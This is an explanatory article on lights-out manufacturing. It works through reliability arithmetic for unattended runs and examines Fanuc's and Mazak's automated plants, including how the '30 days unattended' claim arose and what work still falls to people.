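# Lights-out factories and the human skill they still need

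## What lights-out production means and which work it leaves to people

Lights-out production is manufacturing that continues for a stated length of time with no person on the factory floor. It gets its name because robots and machine tools can work without lighting. They can also do without the heating and air-conditioning that human operators need. According to *What is and why operate a lights out factory*, an explainer from the British engineering institute TWI, the practice began with operators loading their machines at the end of the day shift and leaving them to finish the job. Automatic feeding then allowed a machine to go on to another part. An unattended run is the time a machine, line or plant works before a person must come to it.

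English-language writers also use "dark factory", usually as a translation of the Chinese *heideng gongchang*, which covers single workshops as well as whole plants. In *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Wu and Hong (2026) describe the conversion of three workshops at Shenyang Machine Tool to "dark factories".

Whole plants that run this way are rare. Siemens, which sells software for such plants, says so in *Lights-out manufacturing*. Its page *Lights-out factory* treats single lights-out cells as more common and suggests a "lights-sparse" floor, where only certain operations run without people. Product variety explains much of this rarity. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, finds the convincing results in high-volume work with few variants. For example, a machining cell that makes one part for weeks can run through a night shift unattended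 if it has pallet changers, robot loaders, gauges that measure parts during machining, and tool-wear monitoring. A change in the product mix, or one fixture drifting out of tolerance, can disrupt production. Workshops with short production runs rarely earn back the cost of the equipment.

### An empty floor and a plant that needs nobody

Descriptions of these plants often mix up three claims of different strength. The weakest is that nobody touches the product, which is true of a robot welding line in a car plant even if technicians walk beside the cages all day. A stronger claim is that nobody is on the floor while the plant runs, which is the proper meaning of "lights-out". The strongest is that the plant needs nobody at all, on the floor or elsewhere. Such a plant would have to repair and redesign itself. Engineers discuss this possibility in terms of closure, the share of its parts, energy,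 information and labor that a production system supplies to itself.

An ore-processing plant that Wu and Hong visited, owned by a mining subsidiary of the steelmaker Ansteel, shows that a plant can have an empty floor and still have operators. Robots do the inspecting and sweeping in a hall with two large ball mills, rotating drums that grind ore. The staff run the whole process from a control center two kilometers away.

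When the reporters Wu and Hong visited Shenyang Machine Tool at ten in the evening, they saw almost nobody, while driverless carts carried workpieces to more than ten large machining centers. A workshop manager told them that one worker used to tend one or two machines at most, loading and unloading by hand, and that the automated line had raised productivity by 50%. These figures cover operating and loading the machines, and Wu and Hong give none for maintenance.

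*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a long survey of AI systems that act on the physical world, defines a lights-out factory as one with no standing human presence on the floor. It adds that human work moves to exception handling, supervision and maintenance, and that the cost of this work becomes a main economic variable instead of an overhead. The survey traces the point to Bainbridge's 1983 work on automation.

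### The kinds of work in a plant

Unattended production removes some work but not all of it. The table shows what happens to eight kinds of work while nobody is on the factory floor.

| Kind of work | What it consists of | While nobody is on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | Starting machines, watching them, correcting them | Control programs do it |
| Loading | Bringing in raw parts, taking out finished ones | Robots and pallet changers do it, until the stock runs out |
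| Changeover | Switching a line to another product: tools, fixtures, programs | People do it beforehand, except for variants already tooled and programmed |
| Minor stoppages | Freeing a jammed part, resetting a sensor | The machine recovers alone, or it stands still |
| Preventive maintenance | Cleaning, lubrication and part replacement before a failure | Mostly waits for the next attended shift |
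| Corrective repair | Diagnosing and fixing a machine after a failure | Waits for a person, apart from faults that a remote engineer can fix in software |
| Process engineering | Choosing speeds, tools and tolerances; writing programs | Continues in an office |
| Redesign | Changing the product or the line itself | Continues in an office |

Only operating and loading disappear from the floor completely. Changeover and preventive maintenance move to other hours. Manufacturers interviewed in *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020) likewise said that people were still necessary or cheaper for moving material between work cells, cleaning machines, maintenance and troubleshooting. Several also reported a shift toward more skilled work such as robot programming. The interviews are six years old, and mobile robots have since taken over some of the carrying, as at Shenyang.

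Maintenance is hard to eliminate because some failures still occur despite preventive work. Electropedia's *preventive maintenance* (2024), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, describes this as work that mitigates degradation and reduces the probability of failure. *Corrective maintenance*, from the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur, calls repair after a breakdown inevitable.

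Minor stops are easier to overlook. leanmanufacturing.online's *How is a Minor Stop Defined?* defines one as a halt that somebody can end within seconds or minutes by removing or repositioning a workpiece, such as a bottle jammed on a conveyor. According to Industry Forum's *The 16 Losses In Total Productive Maintenance* (2015), these halts usually last under a minute and plants often do not record them. Managers planning a factory's first unattended night may therefore not know how many times per shift operators clear these stops by hand.

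The operators may also have been doing part of the maintenance. The US Environmental Protection Agency describes how plants using total productive maintenance, a method for cutting losses from equipment, train workers to look after the machines they run. When such a plant removes its operators, someone else has to notice problems such as leaking seals.

### Where the skill sits

The location of the people who do the remaining work matters a good deal. Resident skill is the ability of people who work at the plant to set up, maintain and repair the equipment. Visiting skill belongs mostly to field service engineers, who work for the equipment maker and travel to customers' plants. Some makers station these engineers at a customer's plant permanently, which makes them effectively resident, although they still work for the maker. People with remote skill work over a network, either from the manufacturer's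 own control room or from a remote service center, where an equipment maker monitors and diagnoses its customers' machines.

Standard terminology divides maintenance a little differently. Electropedia's *on-site maintenance* (2015) covers any maintenance at the place of use, whether by the plant's own mechanic or a visitor from the manufacturer. Electropedia's *remote maintenance* (2015) covers maintenance without direct personnel access to the item, such as through remote-controlled equipment or software maintenance over a network. An engineer in another city can read an error log, change a setting or restart a controller, but replacing a seized bearing requires someone at the machine or a remote-controlled device that somebody has already installed there.

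*Cyber-Physical Digital Factory Architecture as the Enabler of Disembodied Work* (2026) proposes a factory designed around the skills of remote operators. Machines work on their own as long as preset confidence and safety criteria are met. When one is not, a remote operator takes control through an extended-reality interface. The evidence so far comes from three systems, for machining, abrasive finishing and disassembly, which have never run together as one factory.

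Ordinary plants are further behind. According to Singh, many installations sold as digital twins, software models that mirror a machine, are only dashboards fed by sensors, and the model cannot act on the equipment. A person still has to monitor the dashboard. They can do this remotely, but someone has to go to the plant when a machine needs hands-on work.

### The arithmetic of unattended running

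How long a plant can run unattended depends on how often its machines stop and how many must run at once. The simplest model assumes that a machine is equally likely to stop in any hour, however long it has already run. If its mean time between stops is m hours, the chance that it runs for T hours without stopping is exp(−T/m). In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare (2006), a component with 0.05 failures per 1,000 hours has a 60.7% chance of surviving 10,000 hours.

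The assumption is reasonable for well-kept equipment in mid-life. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, describes a failure rate that starts high, stays roughly level for most of the equipment's life and rises again as materials wear out. The assumption is less suited to a cutting tool, which wears out more or less on schedule.

Now put N machines in a line where each must run for any product to come out. If they stop independently of one another, their chances multiply, and the chance of a run of length T without a single stop is

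exp(−NT/m).

The line's mean time between stops is m divided by N. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship systems command, traces this multiplication rule to the German V-1 missile team of the Second World War. Engineers sometimes call the rule Lusser's law.

Suppose a line of 50 machines halts whenever one of them stops, and its owner wants a 90% chance of running for 30 days (720 hours) without a halt. Each machine then needs a mean time between stops of 50 × 720 / 0.105, or about 342,000 hours (39 years). Weidman (2009), in *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment*, reports a specification of 250 hours between failures for a machine that coats silicon wafers with metal. The figure is old and chip equipment is delicate, but the requirement is more than a thousand times higher. A line of 50 such machines would halt every five hours on average.

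Failures are also only part of the count. The chip-equipment standard that Weidman uses, SEMI E10, divides unplanned interruptions into failures and assists. An assist ends when a person or a host computer restarts the machine, with no new parts except specified consumables. The rates add up, so that

1/(time between interruptions) = 1/(time between assists) + 1/(time between failures).

A machine that fails every 250 hours and needs an assist every 10 hours is interrupted every 9.6 hours. For an unattended run, the m in the formula has to account for every assist that a computer cannot handle, so it can be far shorter than the time between failures in a sales brochure.

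That is why minor stoppages so often decide whether a line can run at night. If the line jams half an hour after the last operator leaves, it produces nothing until morning, even if no part has broken. According to leanmanufacturing.online, minor stoppages cause 20% to 40% of all losses on automatic assembly machines, and the machines typically run 100 to 200 cycles between stops before improvement and more than 10,000 afterward. A machine with a ten-second cycle that stops every 200 cycles halts about every 33 minutes and has practically no chance of running through a 12-hour night. With 10,000 cycles between stops, it runs for nearly 28 hours on average and has about a 65% chance of lasting the night.

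### Why the layout matters more than perfect machines

The same machines produce far more when they do not depend on one another. If 50 machines work separately, each with its own stock of parts and a mean time between stops of 1,000 hours, about 49% of them are still running after 720 hours with no intervention. The others also worked for a while before they stopped, so the group delivers about 71% of its full output over the month. If those 50 machines are connected in a strict line, the first stop comes after 20 hours on average, which is under 3% of the month.

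Few real plants sit at either extreme, and much of the engineering for unattended production moves plants away from the strict line. One way to do this is to add a buffer, a stock of part-finished work between two machines. If the buffer holds two hours' worth of parts, the second machine can run for two hours after the first stops. The fault may clear or a technician may arrive in that time, but otherwise the buffer only delays the halt. The stocks at the two ends of a cell also limit how long it can run unattended. Forty loaded pallets that take half an hour each last 20 hours, however reliable the machines are.

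Spare machines do more to keep production running. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"* describes the standard models: parallel units where only one must work, groups of n units where at least r must work, and standby units that stay off until another fails. A machine with a mean time between stops of 1,000 hours has a 49% chance of running for a month without stopping. With four such machines, any of which can do the job alone, the chance that at least one lasts the month is 93%. A single machine would need a mean time between stops of about 10,000 hours to match that. The calculation again assumes that the machines stop independently, but a power cut or a bad batch of raw material would halt all four together.

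A machine also has to stop safely when something goes wrong. Sensors that halt equipment when they detect an overload or a quality problem are a common cause of minor stops, according to leanmanufacturing.online. These stops are a nuisance in an attended plant, but at night they limit the damage. A machine that stops when a tool breaks loses output until morning, while one that keeps cutting can fill a bin with scrap or wreck its spindle.

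A claim of 30 days without people, such as the one attached to the Japanese robot maker Fanuc, therefore means little unless it specifies whether it covers a single cell, a whole plant or a production line. A cell that averages 1,000 hours between stops would run for 30 days without stopping about half the time. A plant of 50 separate cells like this could go 30 days without anyone entering, but about half the cells would be idle by the end. A line of 50 such machines, in which any one stopping halts the rest, would be close to impossible to run for 30 days without people.

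### Availability

Manufacturers more often quote availability, which the engineering society IEEE defines as the mean time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to repair. Other definitions also count planned maintenance and waiting as downtime, so figures from two plants may not be comparable.

A machine can have high availability and still be unable to run unattended for long. If it jams once an hour and an operator needs 30 seconds to clear it, it is available 99% of the time but will almost certainly stop during a 12-hour night with no operator. A machine that fails every 1,000 hours and takes 48 hours to fix is available only 95% of the time, yet it has a 99% chance of running through the same night without stopping.

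Taking people off the floor can also keep a broken machine down for longer. Weidman separates the mean time to repair, which covers the work and the testing afterward, from the mean time to restore, which also includes the delay before work begins. A technician on site keeps that delay short. If the only person who can fix the machine is a flight away, the delay can last many times longer than the repair.

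The wafer-coating machine in his example had a typical availability of 90%, and planned maintenance took up about 7% of its time. That maintenance comes to roughly 50 hours over 30 days, so on its normal maintenance schedule the machine could not have run untouched for a month even if it had never failed.

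## Fanuc: robots that build robots

Fanuc is a Japanese company that makes industrial robots, machine tools and computer controls for machine tools. According to its company profile (Fanuc, 2024), it began in 1955 as a project team inside what is now Fujitsu, became a separate company in 1972 and moved its headquarters to the foot of Mount Fuji in 1984. It had built a million robots by September 2023, according to *FANUC Announces Production of its One Millionth Robot* (FANUC America, 2023).

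Fanuc uses its own robots to make new ones in its factories. Most of the evidence about these factories comes from the company itself. BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A-Z* (2010) quotes a Bloomberg Businessweek article in which a board member joked that even he could not get in.

### The plant of 1981

Fanuc, then named Fujitsu Fanuc, announced its first robot-making plant at a conference in Tokyo in September 1980. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) collects the details from earlier reports. The plant stood near Lake Yamanaka, close to Mount Fuji, and cost $38 million. It started work in January 1981, with minicomputers controlling the robots, and ran unattended for one or two shifts out of three. Fanuc expected 100 people to produce about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in the first year. It hoped to reach $300 million with 200 people within five years,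 less than a tenth of the workforce an ordinary machine factory would need for the same output.

These were forecasts, and Freitas and Merkle give no results to compare with them. The shift pattern is more informative, because if one or two shifts in three ran unattended, people were in the plant for the rest of the day. They could then load stock, change tools, maintain the machines and assemble whatever the robots could not.

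Fanuc's own chronology claims only that the plant did unmanned machining at night. Machining, or cutting metal parts to shape, is easier to leave unattended than assembly because the machine grips one part firmly the whole time. Fanuc's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes a factory for sheet metal cabinets, opened in 2000, as the company's first attempt at full automation. The 1981 plant was therefore probably a staffed factory whose machine tools kept cutting through the night. Japan's industry ministry had already used the term "unmanned" for a study of such factories, but it was too strong a word for this plant.

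Citing Toth-Fejel, Freitas and Merkle also write that the plant was uneconomic and eventually shut down, and that Fanuc revived it in April 1998. In the new version, one two-armed robot assembled smaller robots, using a 3D vision sensor and six force sensors to correct errors in the parts' positions. Elsewhere in the factory, an automated warehouse supplied parts for assembling larger robots.

Other sources support this story only in part. *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) reported that Fanuc was assembling motors with many robots in a new factory. *Fanuc combines machining and assembly in FMS* (1983) describes a new factory for servo motors, the precisely controlled motors that move robot joints and machine tools. Robots there both loaded the machine tools and assembled the motors. So about two years after opening its first unattended plant, Fanuc was extending the approach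 to assembly, which would be odd if the approach had just failed. Fanuc's chronology lists no closure or reopening, although companies seldom list their closures.

Both accounts could be true if Fanuc scrapped or rebuilt the equipment that assembled robots but continued unattended machining. In any case, the story of the failure rests on one secondhand remark, so it is weak evidence that unattended production did not pay.

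### Where the 30 days come from

In June 2003, Christopher Null and Brian Caulfield reported in the American magazine Business 2.0 that Fanuc built about 50 robots every 24 hours and ran unsupervised for up to 30 days. Later descriptions of Fanuc often repeat both figures. Gary Zywiol, a Fanuc vice president, told Null and Caulfield that the company switched off the heating and air-conditioning as well as the lights.

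In the 2002 entry of its chronology, Fanuc states that robot cells had come into practical use, "enabling 720 hours of continuous unmanned operation", or 30 days. A robot cell is a small group of machine tools with robots that load and unload them. *Direct input and output system* (Kusuda, 2008) also refers to a 720-hour unattended manufacturing system at Fanuc. The 30-day figure therefore began as how long a robot cell, rather than a whole factory, could run unattended. In the Japanese text of the chronology, Fanuc says only that such a run had become possible, not that a cell had completed one.

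Freitas and Merkle instead report that a cell announced in June 2002 could machine for 72 hours. They may have dropped a zero, since Fanuc and Kusuda both give 720. But they also mention a Fanuc system launched in March 2003 that could machine around the clock for seven days. Fanuc would have had little reason to advertise a week if its cells could already run for a month. The 720 hours may have been a design figure that working cells did not reach for some time.

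Later writers applied the cell's number to the whole factory. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) cites "one estimate" that the factory can run untended for up to 30 days. A GlobalSpec blog post goes further, claiming that people enter the factory only after a month, and only to remove and ship what the robots have made.

As with the 50 cells considered earlier, a figure for one cell does not apply to a whole plant. Fanuc's machining plant at Tsukuba, northeast of Tokyo, has 13 robot cells. Even if each had a 95% chance of running for a month without stopping, and they stopped independently, all 13 would do so only about half the time.

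The figure of 50 robots a day, or 1,500 a month, is out of date. When Fanuc had built its 750,000th robot, IFR's *FANUC produces 750,000th robot* put production at around 8,000 a month and capacity at up to 11,000. Fanuc then enlarged its Tsukuba robot factories, which it covered in *NEWS 2023-Ⅲ* (2023). By June 2024, Fanuc gave capacities of 7,400 robots a month at headquarters and 8,000 at Tsukuba, together more than 500 a day.

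### Feeding a machine for a month

At half an hour per part, one machine tool uses 1,440 workpieces in a month-long run of 720 hours, and a cell of five uses 7,200. In a conventional automatic system, a person clamps each workpiece to a fixture on a pallet during the day, so a month-long run would require thousands of loaded pallets before it began. If a robot can clamp each workpiece when its turn comes, the store only has to hold loose workpieces.

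Kusuda argues that accounts of Fanuc's unattended production cover the intelligent robots but leave out material handling. He describes a "direct input-output system", devised by Tetsuro Mori of the Japanese company Seibu Electric, as integral to the unmanned factory. He says Fanuc used the concept throughout its production facilities and that smaller firms could benefit from it too. Kusuda's account comes from an interview with Mori, who had an obvious interest in getting the credit. The emphasis on material handling is still reasonable, because a robot with nothing to load sits idle.

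Fanuc's present plants show how the handling works. In the factory that makes parts for servo motors, an automated warehouse delivers workpieces to the machining cells, where robots load and unload the machines. At Tsukuba, which opened in September 2018 and covers about 40,000 square meters, the company has automated the flow of parts from arrival to assembly. Fanuc's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes the steps:

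- Raw workpieces arrive lying at random. A robot picks them up with an electromagnet or a vacuum hand, depending on the material, and can switch between hands with different fingers for awkward shapes.
- Driverless carts link the receiving area to the machining cells. Each cell has four to six machine tools and four to six robots.
- A vision sensor finds the workpiece, and a robot grips it with a hand that adjusts to its size and places it in the machine.
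- After cutting, a large robot holds the part while a small one removes the rough edges. People used to fix each part in a holder for this job.
- Robots feed finished parts to a measuring machine, and a conveyor takes them to the robot factory next door.

Minor stoppages are the main threat to a long run. Fanuc says preventing them is key to operating the plant. If a vision sensor fails to find a workpiece, for example, the cell tries again instead of halting.

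A second try at a failed pick can keep a cell running much longer. Suppose a cell picks up ten parts an hour and its sensor misses one in a thousand. If every miss stops the cell, it stops every 100 hours on average and has almost no chance of running for 720 hours, or 30 days. If half the misses clear on a second try, the average rises to 200 hours, but the chance of lasting 30 days is still only 3%. If 99% clear, the cell averages 10,000 hours between such stops and has a 93% chance. The benefit therefore depends largely on why the sensor missed. A second try may succeed if the light caught the part badly, but if the lens is dirty, trying again does not remove the cause.

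Other manufacturers had the same trouble. Yamafuji's *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots* (2009) investigated parts feeding at seven plants, each owned by a different company. He found that even where machines could do all the direct work, someone had to be there to fix jams. He called this worker "a human island". After simulations and experiments on a pilot plant, Yamafuji was confident that intelligent robots could take over the job. Fanuc's automatic retries do a small part of it, but they only handle stoppages that the engineers foresaw.

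### Twenty-two years in the sheet metal factory

The best evidence on maintenance comes from the factory that makes cabinets for Fanuc's robot controllers. Robots there cut, bend, weld and paint sheet metal. In other sheet-metal factories, operators generally work alongside the equipment. Fanuc's short published history of the factory is more useful than most company accounts because it mentions problems as well as improvements.

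| Start | Building | Problem or aim | What Fanuc changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | No. 1 | Full automation of cabinet making | Robots for cutting, bending, welding and painting; parts handling remained inefficient and minor stoppages remained a problem |
| 2011 | No. 2 | Machines waiting for parts, unreliable operation, weld quality, faults in the robots' cable harnesses | New layout with stores and buffers, built-in robot vision, servo-driven welding guns, a different robot arm |
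| 2016 | No. 3 | Defects arising in the plant | Checks on bending angles, welded studs and cable clamps; more compact equipment |
| 2022 | No. 1, renewed | Bottlenecks, cable faults, cleaning of dies | More cutting machines, consolidated welding, wireless devices, automatic die cleaning |

The cables on a robot bend every time the arm moves, and the wires inside eventually break. A half-broken wire can also cause an intermittent fault, which is hard to trace even with a technician standing next to the robot. Fanuc first changed the arm, which it says dramatically reduced the trouble. Eleven years later, in 2022, it replaced some wired devices around the robots with wireless ones, so there was less cable to break.

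Most of the other changes also prevent problems. Better vision reduces failed pickups, the buffers cut waiting time, and the inspections added in 2016 catch bad bends and welds before they cause trouble later in production. Only the die-cleaning devices in this history take over a maintenance task. A die is the tool that shapes the metal, and it needs cleaning because dirt can mark the next sheet. Cleaning suits a machine because it is frequent and much the same each time. Fanuc describes no device in this factory that diagnoses a fault or replaces a failed part.

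Building No. 3 had 25% more capacity than the similarly sized No. 2, and the renewed No. 1 has 40% more than No. 3, or 75% more than No. 2. Fanuc has worked on a single type of product for two decades, with its own robots and engineers, but it still plans to have some people on the newest line. Its stated goal for that line is "operating compact equipment for long hours with minimal staff".

*More Robots = More Jobs* (Anderson, 2014) describes a visit to a Fanuc factory with a busload of people during an open house in April 2014. Rows of machines ran untended, and the group stared at the one worker they could see, who was carrying what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment. This was only one factory, and Anderson was guessing at the man's task, but the guess fits the company's history, since Fanuc was still working on how to automate cleaning eight years later.

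Fanuc also tries to lengthen the time between failures by testing its products before they reach any factory. It runs accelerated life tests on many samples in a dedicated building, the largest in its research area, under harsher conditions than customers would impose. Its slogan there is "Reliable, Predictable, Easy to Repair". The Japanese version is more explicit: the product does not break, it gives warning before it breaks, and people can fix it quickly if it does break.

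Fanuc has an advantage that few of its customers share, because the research divisions that design its robots and controls are on the same site as its headquarters factories. If a robot in the cabinet plant fails in an unfamiliar way, the people who designed it are nearby. In Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021), Shinichi Tanzawa, then head of Fanuc Europe, said that the company feeds its factory experience back into product development. A customer who buys an identical cell doesn't have the designers on site, although Fanuc does sell remote monitoring for its robots.

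### Changeover and supplies

A plant can run for a month on one part and still need a person whenever the product changes. In June 2024 Fanuc moved the machining of motor parts from two older factories into a new one and automated some of the setup work. Fanuc's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* gives changing chuck jaws on lathes and supplying cutting fluid as examples.

A lathe spins a part while a tool cuts it. The chuck holds the part in jaws that have to suit its diameter and shape, so a thin motor shaft and a wide flange may need different jaws. If a person has to change them, the lathe can make only one family of parts overnight. Automatic jaw exchange lets it switch between families during an unattended run, if each family has its jaws in the store and a tested program. Automatic supply of cutting fluid, which cools and lubricates the cut, gives workers one less reason to visit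 the machine.

The automated changeover covers products that Fanuc already makes. For a new motor, an engineer still has to choose or design the jaws, write the machining program and check the first parts. Fanuc's parts are also well suited to automation because the company designs both the motors and the cells that machine them, whereas a contract machine shop has to take whatever shapes its customers send.

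The new factory is also a more comfortable place to work. In the old machining plants, a mist of cutting fluid spread through the air. Fanuc has now put the machines that produce it beneath the exhaust system and improved the ventilation, to bring conditions up to those of an ordinary assembly factory. At Tsukuba, Fanuc controls temperature and humidity partly to protect workers from heatstroke. Zywiol's description of a plant with the heating and air-conditioning off does not fit these buildings, because Fanuc expects people to work in them.

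### Where people still assemble

Automated machining at Tsukuba also has limits. Fanuc says visual inspection and screw inspection are still difficult to automate, so people presumably do at least part of this work.

People have a larger role in assembling some Fanuc products. The table combines monthly capacities from the 2024 profile with descriptions from Fanuc's *Introduction of Factories*. Robodrills are small machining centers, Roboshots are injection-molding machines, and Robocuts cut metal with an electrically charged wire.

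| Product | Monthly capacity | How Fanuc describes assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Servo motors | 220,000 | Highly automated, from retrieving parts to packaging |
| Servo amplifiers | 110,000 | Robots carry out all processes up to testing |
| Machine and robot controls | 39,000 | Robots do complex tasks that once needed people |
| Robots | 15,400 | Robots assemble robots, with automatic transport and testing |
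| Robodrills | 2,500 | Robots assemble units such as tool changers; spindles are a joint job for robots and workers |
| Roboshots | 600 | Workers and robots assemble heavy parts together |
| Robocuts | 150 | Workers and robots assemble heavy parts together |

Fanuc mentions human assemblers only for the three products with the smallest volumes. Its lines make up to 220,000 servo motors a month, which spreads the cost of automation over many units. At 150 Robocuts a month, the same investment would be hard to recover, and the heavy parts are awkward to handle. This matches Singh's finding that lights-out production works best at high volume with few variants. Fanuc's use of human assemblers is notable because the company makes its own robots and has a strong commercial reason to show them working alone.

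Production of the machine is partly automated, but Fanuc still uses workers to assemble the spindle, the rotating shaft that drives the cutting tool. Small errors in assembling it can affect every part the machine later cuts. Fanuc also uses many collaborative robots on this job, a type designed to work beside people without a safety fence.

Robot assembly is more automated, but Fanuc does not say that robots install every cable and screw, so people may still do some of the work. The company says that a large number of robots make robots, and that each finished robot travels automatically to a test area, runs continuously and is inspected before shipping.

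### Four people on the floor

Accounts of staffing at Fanuc tend to give very small numbers. Tilley, an expert at the consulting firm McKinsey, writes that four workers per shift supervise the robots at one plant in Oshino, the village where Fanuc has its headquarters. A speaker in the Businessweek article that BLDGBLOG quotes says you might see four people on a factory floor the size of a football field. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a visitor could easily miss someone in a control room or behind a machine.

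Tanzawa said in Controls, Drives & Automation that at some factories only a handful of people work while the whole plant runs automatically. Most factory staff serve as engineers "behind the scenes" instead of doing manual labor, and they receive an alarm by phone when something goes wrong. Fanuc was then using more than 4,000 robots in its factories, and Tanzawa said that production had continued without interruption when the pandemic began. That continuity was a benefit of having few people on the floor, but it also depended on engineers who could answer the alarms.

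Fanuc as a whole employs many more people than these accounts suggest. Its *Notice of Convocation of the 57th Ordinary General Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) lists 4,842 employees at the parent company and 10,040 in the group on March 31, 2026. If each factory needed four people on duty around the clock, with three shifts a day and each worker covering five shifts a week, it would need about 17 employees. Anderson counted 20 factories at the headquarters site in 2014, so together they would need about 340 people, or 7% of the parent company's present workforce.

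Fanuc does not divide the total between production and other work. Many of the remaining employees design products, sell them or repair them for customers, and the parent company also has factories at Mibu, Tsukuba and Hayato. Even so, a count of people on one floor leaves out the assemblers in other buildings and the engineers who wrote the robots' programs. It can also leave out the people who respond to the phone alarms if there is no breakdown during the visit.

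### The parts that Fanuc buys

In the Businessweek article, the speaker who mentioned four people also described the plant as "basically just robots reproducing themselves". Freitas and Merkle add that the robots can assemble copies of themselves only if somebody gives them the parts.

Fanuc makes an unusually large share of those parts. Its factories produce the controls, servo motors and amplifiers, and the Hayato plant in southern Japan makes sensors for the motors. Other plants machine metal components, mold plastic ones and build the controller cabinets.

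Fanuc still depends on outside suppliers. In its 2026 notice to shareholders, it says it buys parts from multiple suppliers and keeps adequate stocks, but it does not identify the parts. Its factory list includes no plant for semiconductor chips, bearings or the reduction gears in robot joints, so the company probably buys all three. Fanuc also needs a supply of raw metal, and the automated process at Tsukuba begins only when the workpieces arrive.

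## Mazak and the plants that run unattended at night

Most of what outsiders know about Fanuc comes from Fanuc, but a visiting engineer wrote an account of Yamazaki Mazak, another Japanese machine tool maker. *Manufacturing Automation in Japan*, by Kemelhor of the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, reports on a February 1986 study tour that included the company's plant at Minokamo, in central Japan. Kemelhor saw the plant as "a serious attempt toward an unmanned factory".

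### Minokamo in 1986

The plant made computer-controlled lathes and milling machines, using about 60 machine tools, 30 robots and some driverless carts. Kemelhor describes a line for large shafts where the equipment put each raw part into a machine, took it out after cutting and carried it to the next station. A main computer and six smaller ones ran the plant, and a panel in the control room displayed the state of every machine. One operator staffed that room on each of the first two shifts. Nobody worked the third shift or Sundays, but the machine tools kept running. If the shifts lasted eight hours, the plant ran without people for 72 hours a week, or 43% of the time.

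Mazak employed about 300 people at Minokamo, 60 of them engineers. Kemelhor saw very few employees on the factory floor and does not say what the others did. Many probably assembled the 250 machines the plant produced each month, since even Fanuc still uses workers to assemble its heavier machines.

The plant manager told the visitors that sales were about $15 million a year, which would be only $5,000 per machine. If he meant $15 million a month, the average price would be a more believable $60,000. The shift pattern does not depend on the sales figure, but it also comes from that single guided tour.

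Kemelhor puts downtime at less than 3% for the machinery that ran continuously. If a typical stop took four hours to fix, 3% downtime would mean about 129 hours between stops, and each machine would have a 94% chance of running through an eight-hour night. By morning, three or four of the 60 machines would have stopped, and the plant would have lost about 3% of the night's output. Over the 32 hours from Saturday night to Monday morning, about 13 machines would stop and the plant would lose 11% of its output, so the Monday shift would begin with repairs. The loss would be larger on a connected line.

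### What the day shift prepares

Plants like Minokamo used flexible manufacturing systems, which are groups of computer-controlled machine tools, joined by automatic transport, that can make a mix of parts. Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School explained how these systems work in a 1988 paper, which Ranta (1989) published in *Trends and Impacts of Computer Integrated Manufacturing*.

At a loading station, somebody clamps a raw part to a pallet and enters its number. The computer then sends for the pallet, finds a free machine and loads the cutting program. Before cutting, the system has to find exactly where the part sits relative to the tool so that it can correct a small misalignment. It can do this at night, but only for pallets that people have already loaded.

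Jaikumar's main example was the Italian gunmaker Beretta, which introduced its first flexible system as a pilot project in 1987. Beretta planned to load 35 pallets at the start of a shift, each with a blank for the receiver, a major part of the gun. The machines would finish all 35 by the end with no operator present. Beretta had not yet managed this, but Jaikumar thought it achievable within a decade. At one receiver every 14 minutes, 35 pallets would last about eight hours, and then somebody would have to unload them and clamp the next batch.

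Cutting tools also limit how long a plant can run unattended. The computer can check whether each machine has the tools for a job and request missing ones from a store, but people still have to sharpen the tools, measure them and load them into the store. If a drill lasts for two hours of cutting and a job uses it constantly, an eight-hour night requires four drills.

The programs take longer to prepare. The one for a Beretta barrel ran to 6,300 lines because the programmer had to specify every movement and a response to every foreseeable problem. If a casting is slightly larger than usual, for example, an operator might notice and adjust the cut, but a program makes that adjustment only if someone has written it in advance.

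Beretta connected an electronic gauge to some of its lathes to catch bad parts before they piled up. The gauge measured four dimensions of each finished part, and the controller compared them with those of earlier parts. A gradual trend suggested a worn tool and a sudden change suggested misaligned jaws, so the controller could correct the cut. An operator still put the parts into the gauge. For the checks to continue overnight, a robot has to do that job, as one now does at Fanuc's Tsukuba plant.

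Repairs have to wait for the day shift, and the absence of an operator makes some of them harder. Jaikumar judged diagnosis an order of magnitude more complex in a flexible system than at a machine with an operator. If a part comes out the wrong size, the tool may be worn, or there may be a poor fit between tool and spindle, part and fixture, fixture and pallet, or pallet and machine. An engineer needs to know which tools, machine and program produced the part. Errors caused by heat are especially hard to diagnose, because the machine may have cooled and the error disappeared by the time an engineer arrives in the morning. A skilled machinist on duty could have noticed the vibration or distortion as it happened.

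*Failure rate distributions for flexible manufacturing systems*, an empirical study of breakdowns, likewise notes that maintenance gained importance as more factories installed this equipment.

### Jaikumar's case for engineering skill

Jaikumar compared American and Japanese systems in *Postindustrial Manufacturing*, a 1986 article in Harvard Business Review. In the 1988 paper he drew on his studies of more than 100 systems worldwide. He saw Japanese plants that ran unattended at night as a sign of where manufacturing was heading. He concluded that very small teams of highly skilled generalists were remarkably likely to succeed, and he wanted the same engineers to design a system, run it and keep improving it.

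His reasoning follows from the preparation a night run needs. In an ordinary plant, workers can make up for a poor fixture or an incomplete program while production continues. An unattended system has no workers to do this, so the engineers have to find such problems before the first part is made. If a fixture fails overnight, the person who designed it is well placed to work out why.

He also gives figures for one unnamed factory before and after automation, holding its output constant.

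| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of part made per month | 543 | 543 |
| Parts made per month | 11,120 | 11,120 |
| Floor space | 16,500 m² | 6,600 m² |
| Machine tools | 90 | 43 |
| Operators, over three shifts | 170 | 36 |
| Distribution and production-control workers, over three shifts | 25 | 3 |
| Average processing time, including assembly and waiting | 91 days | 30 days |

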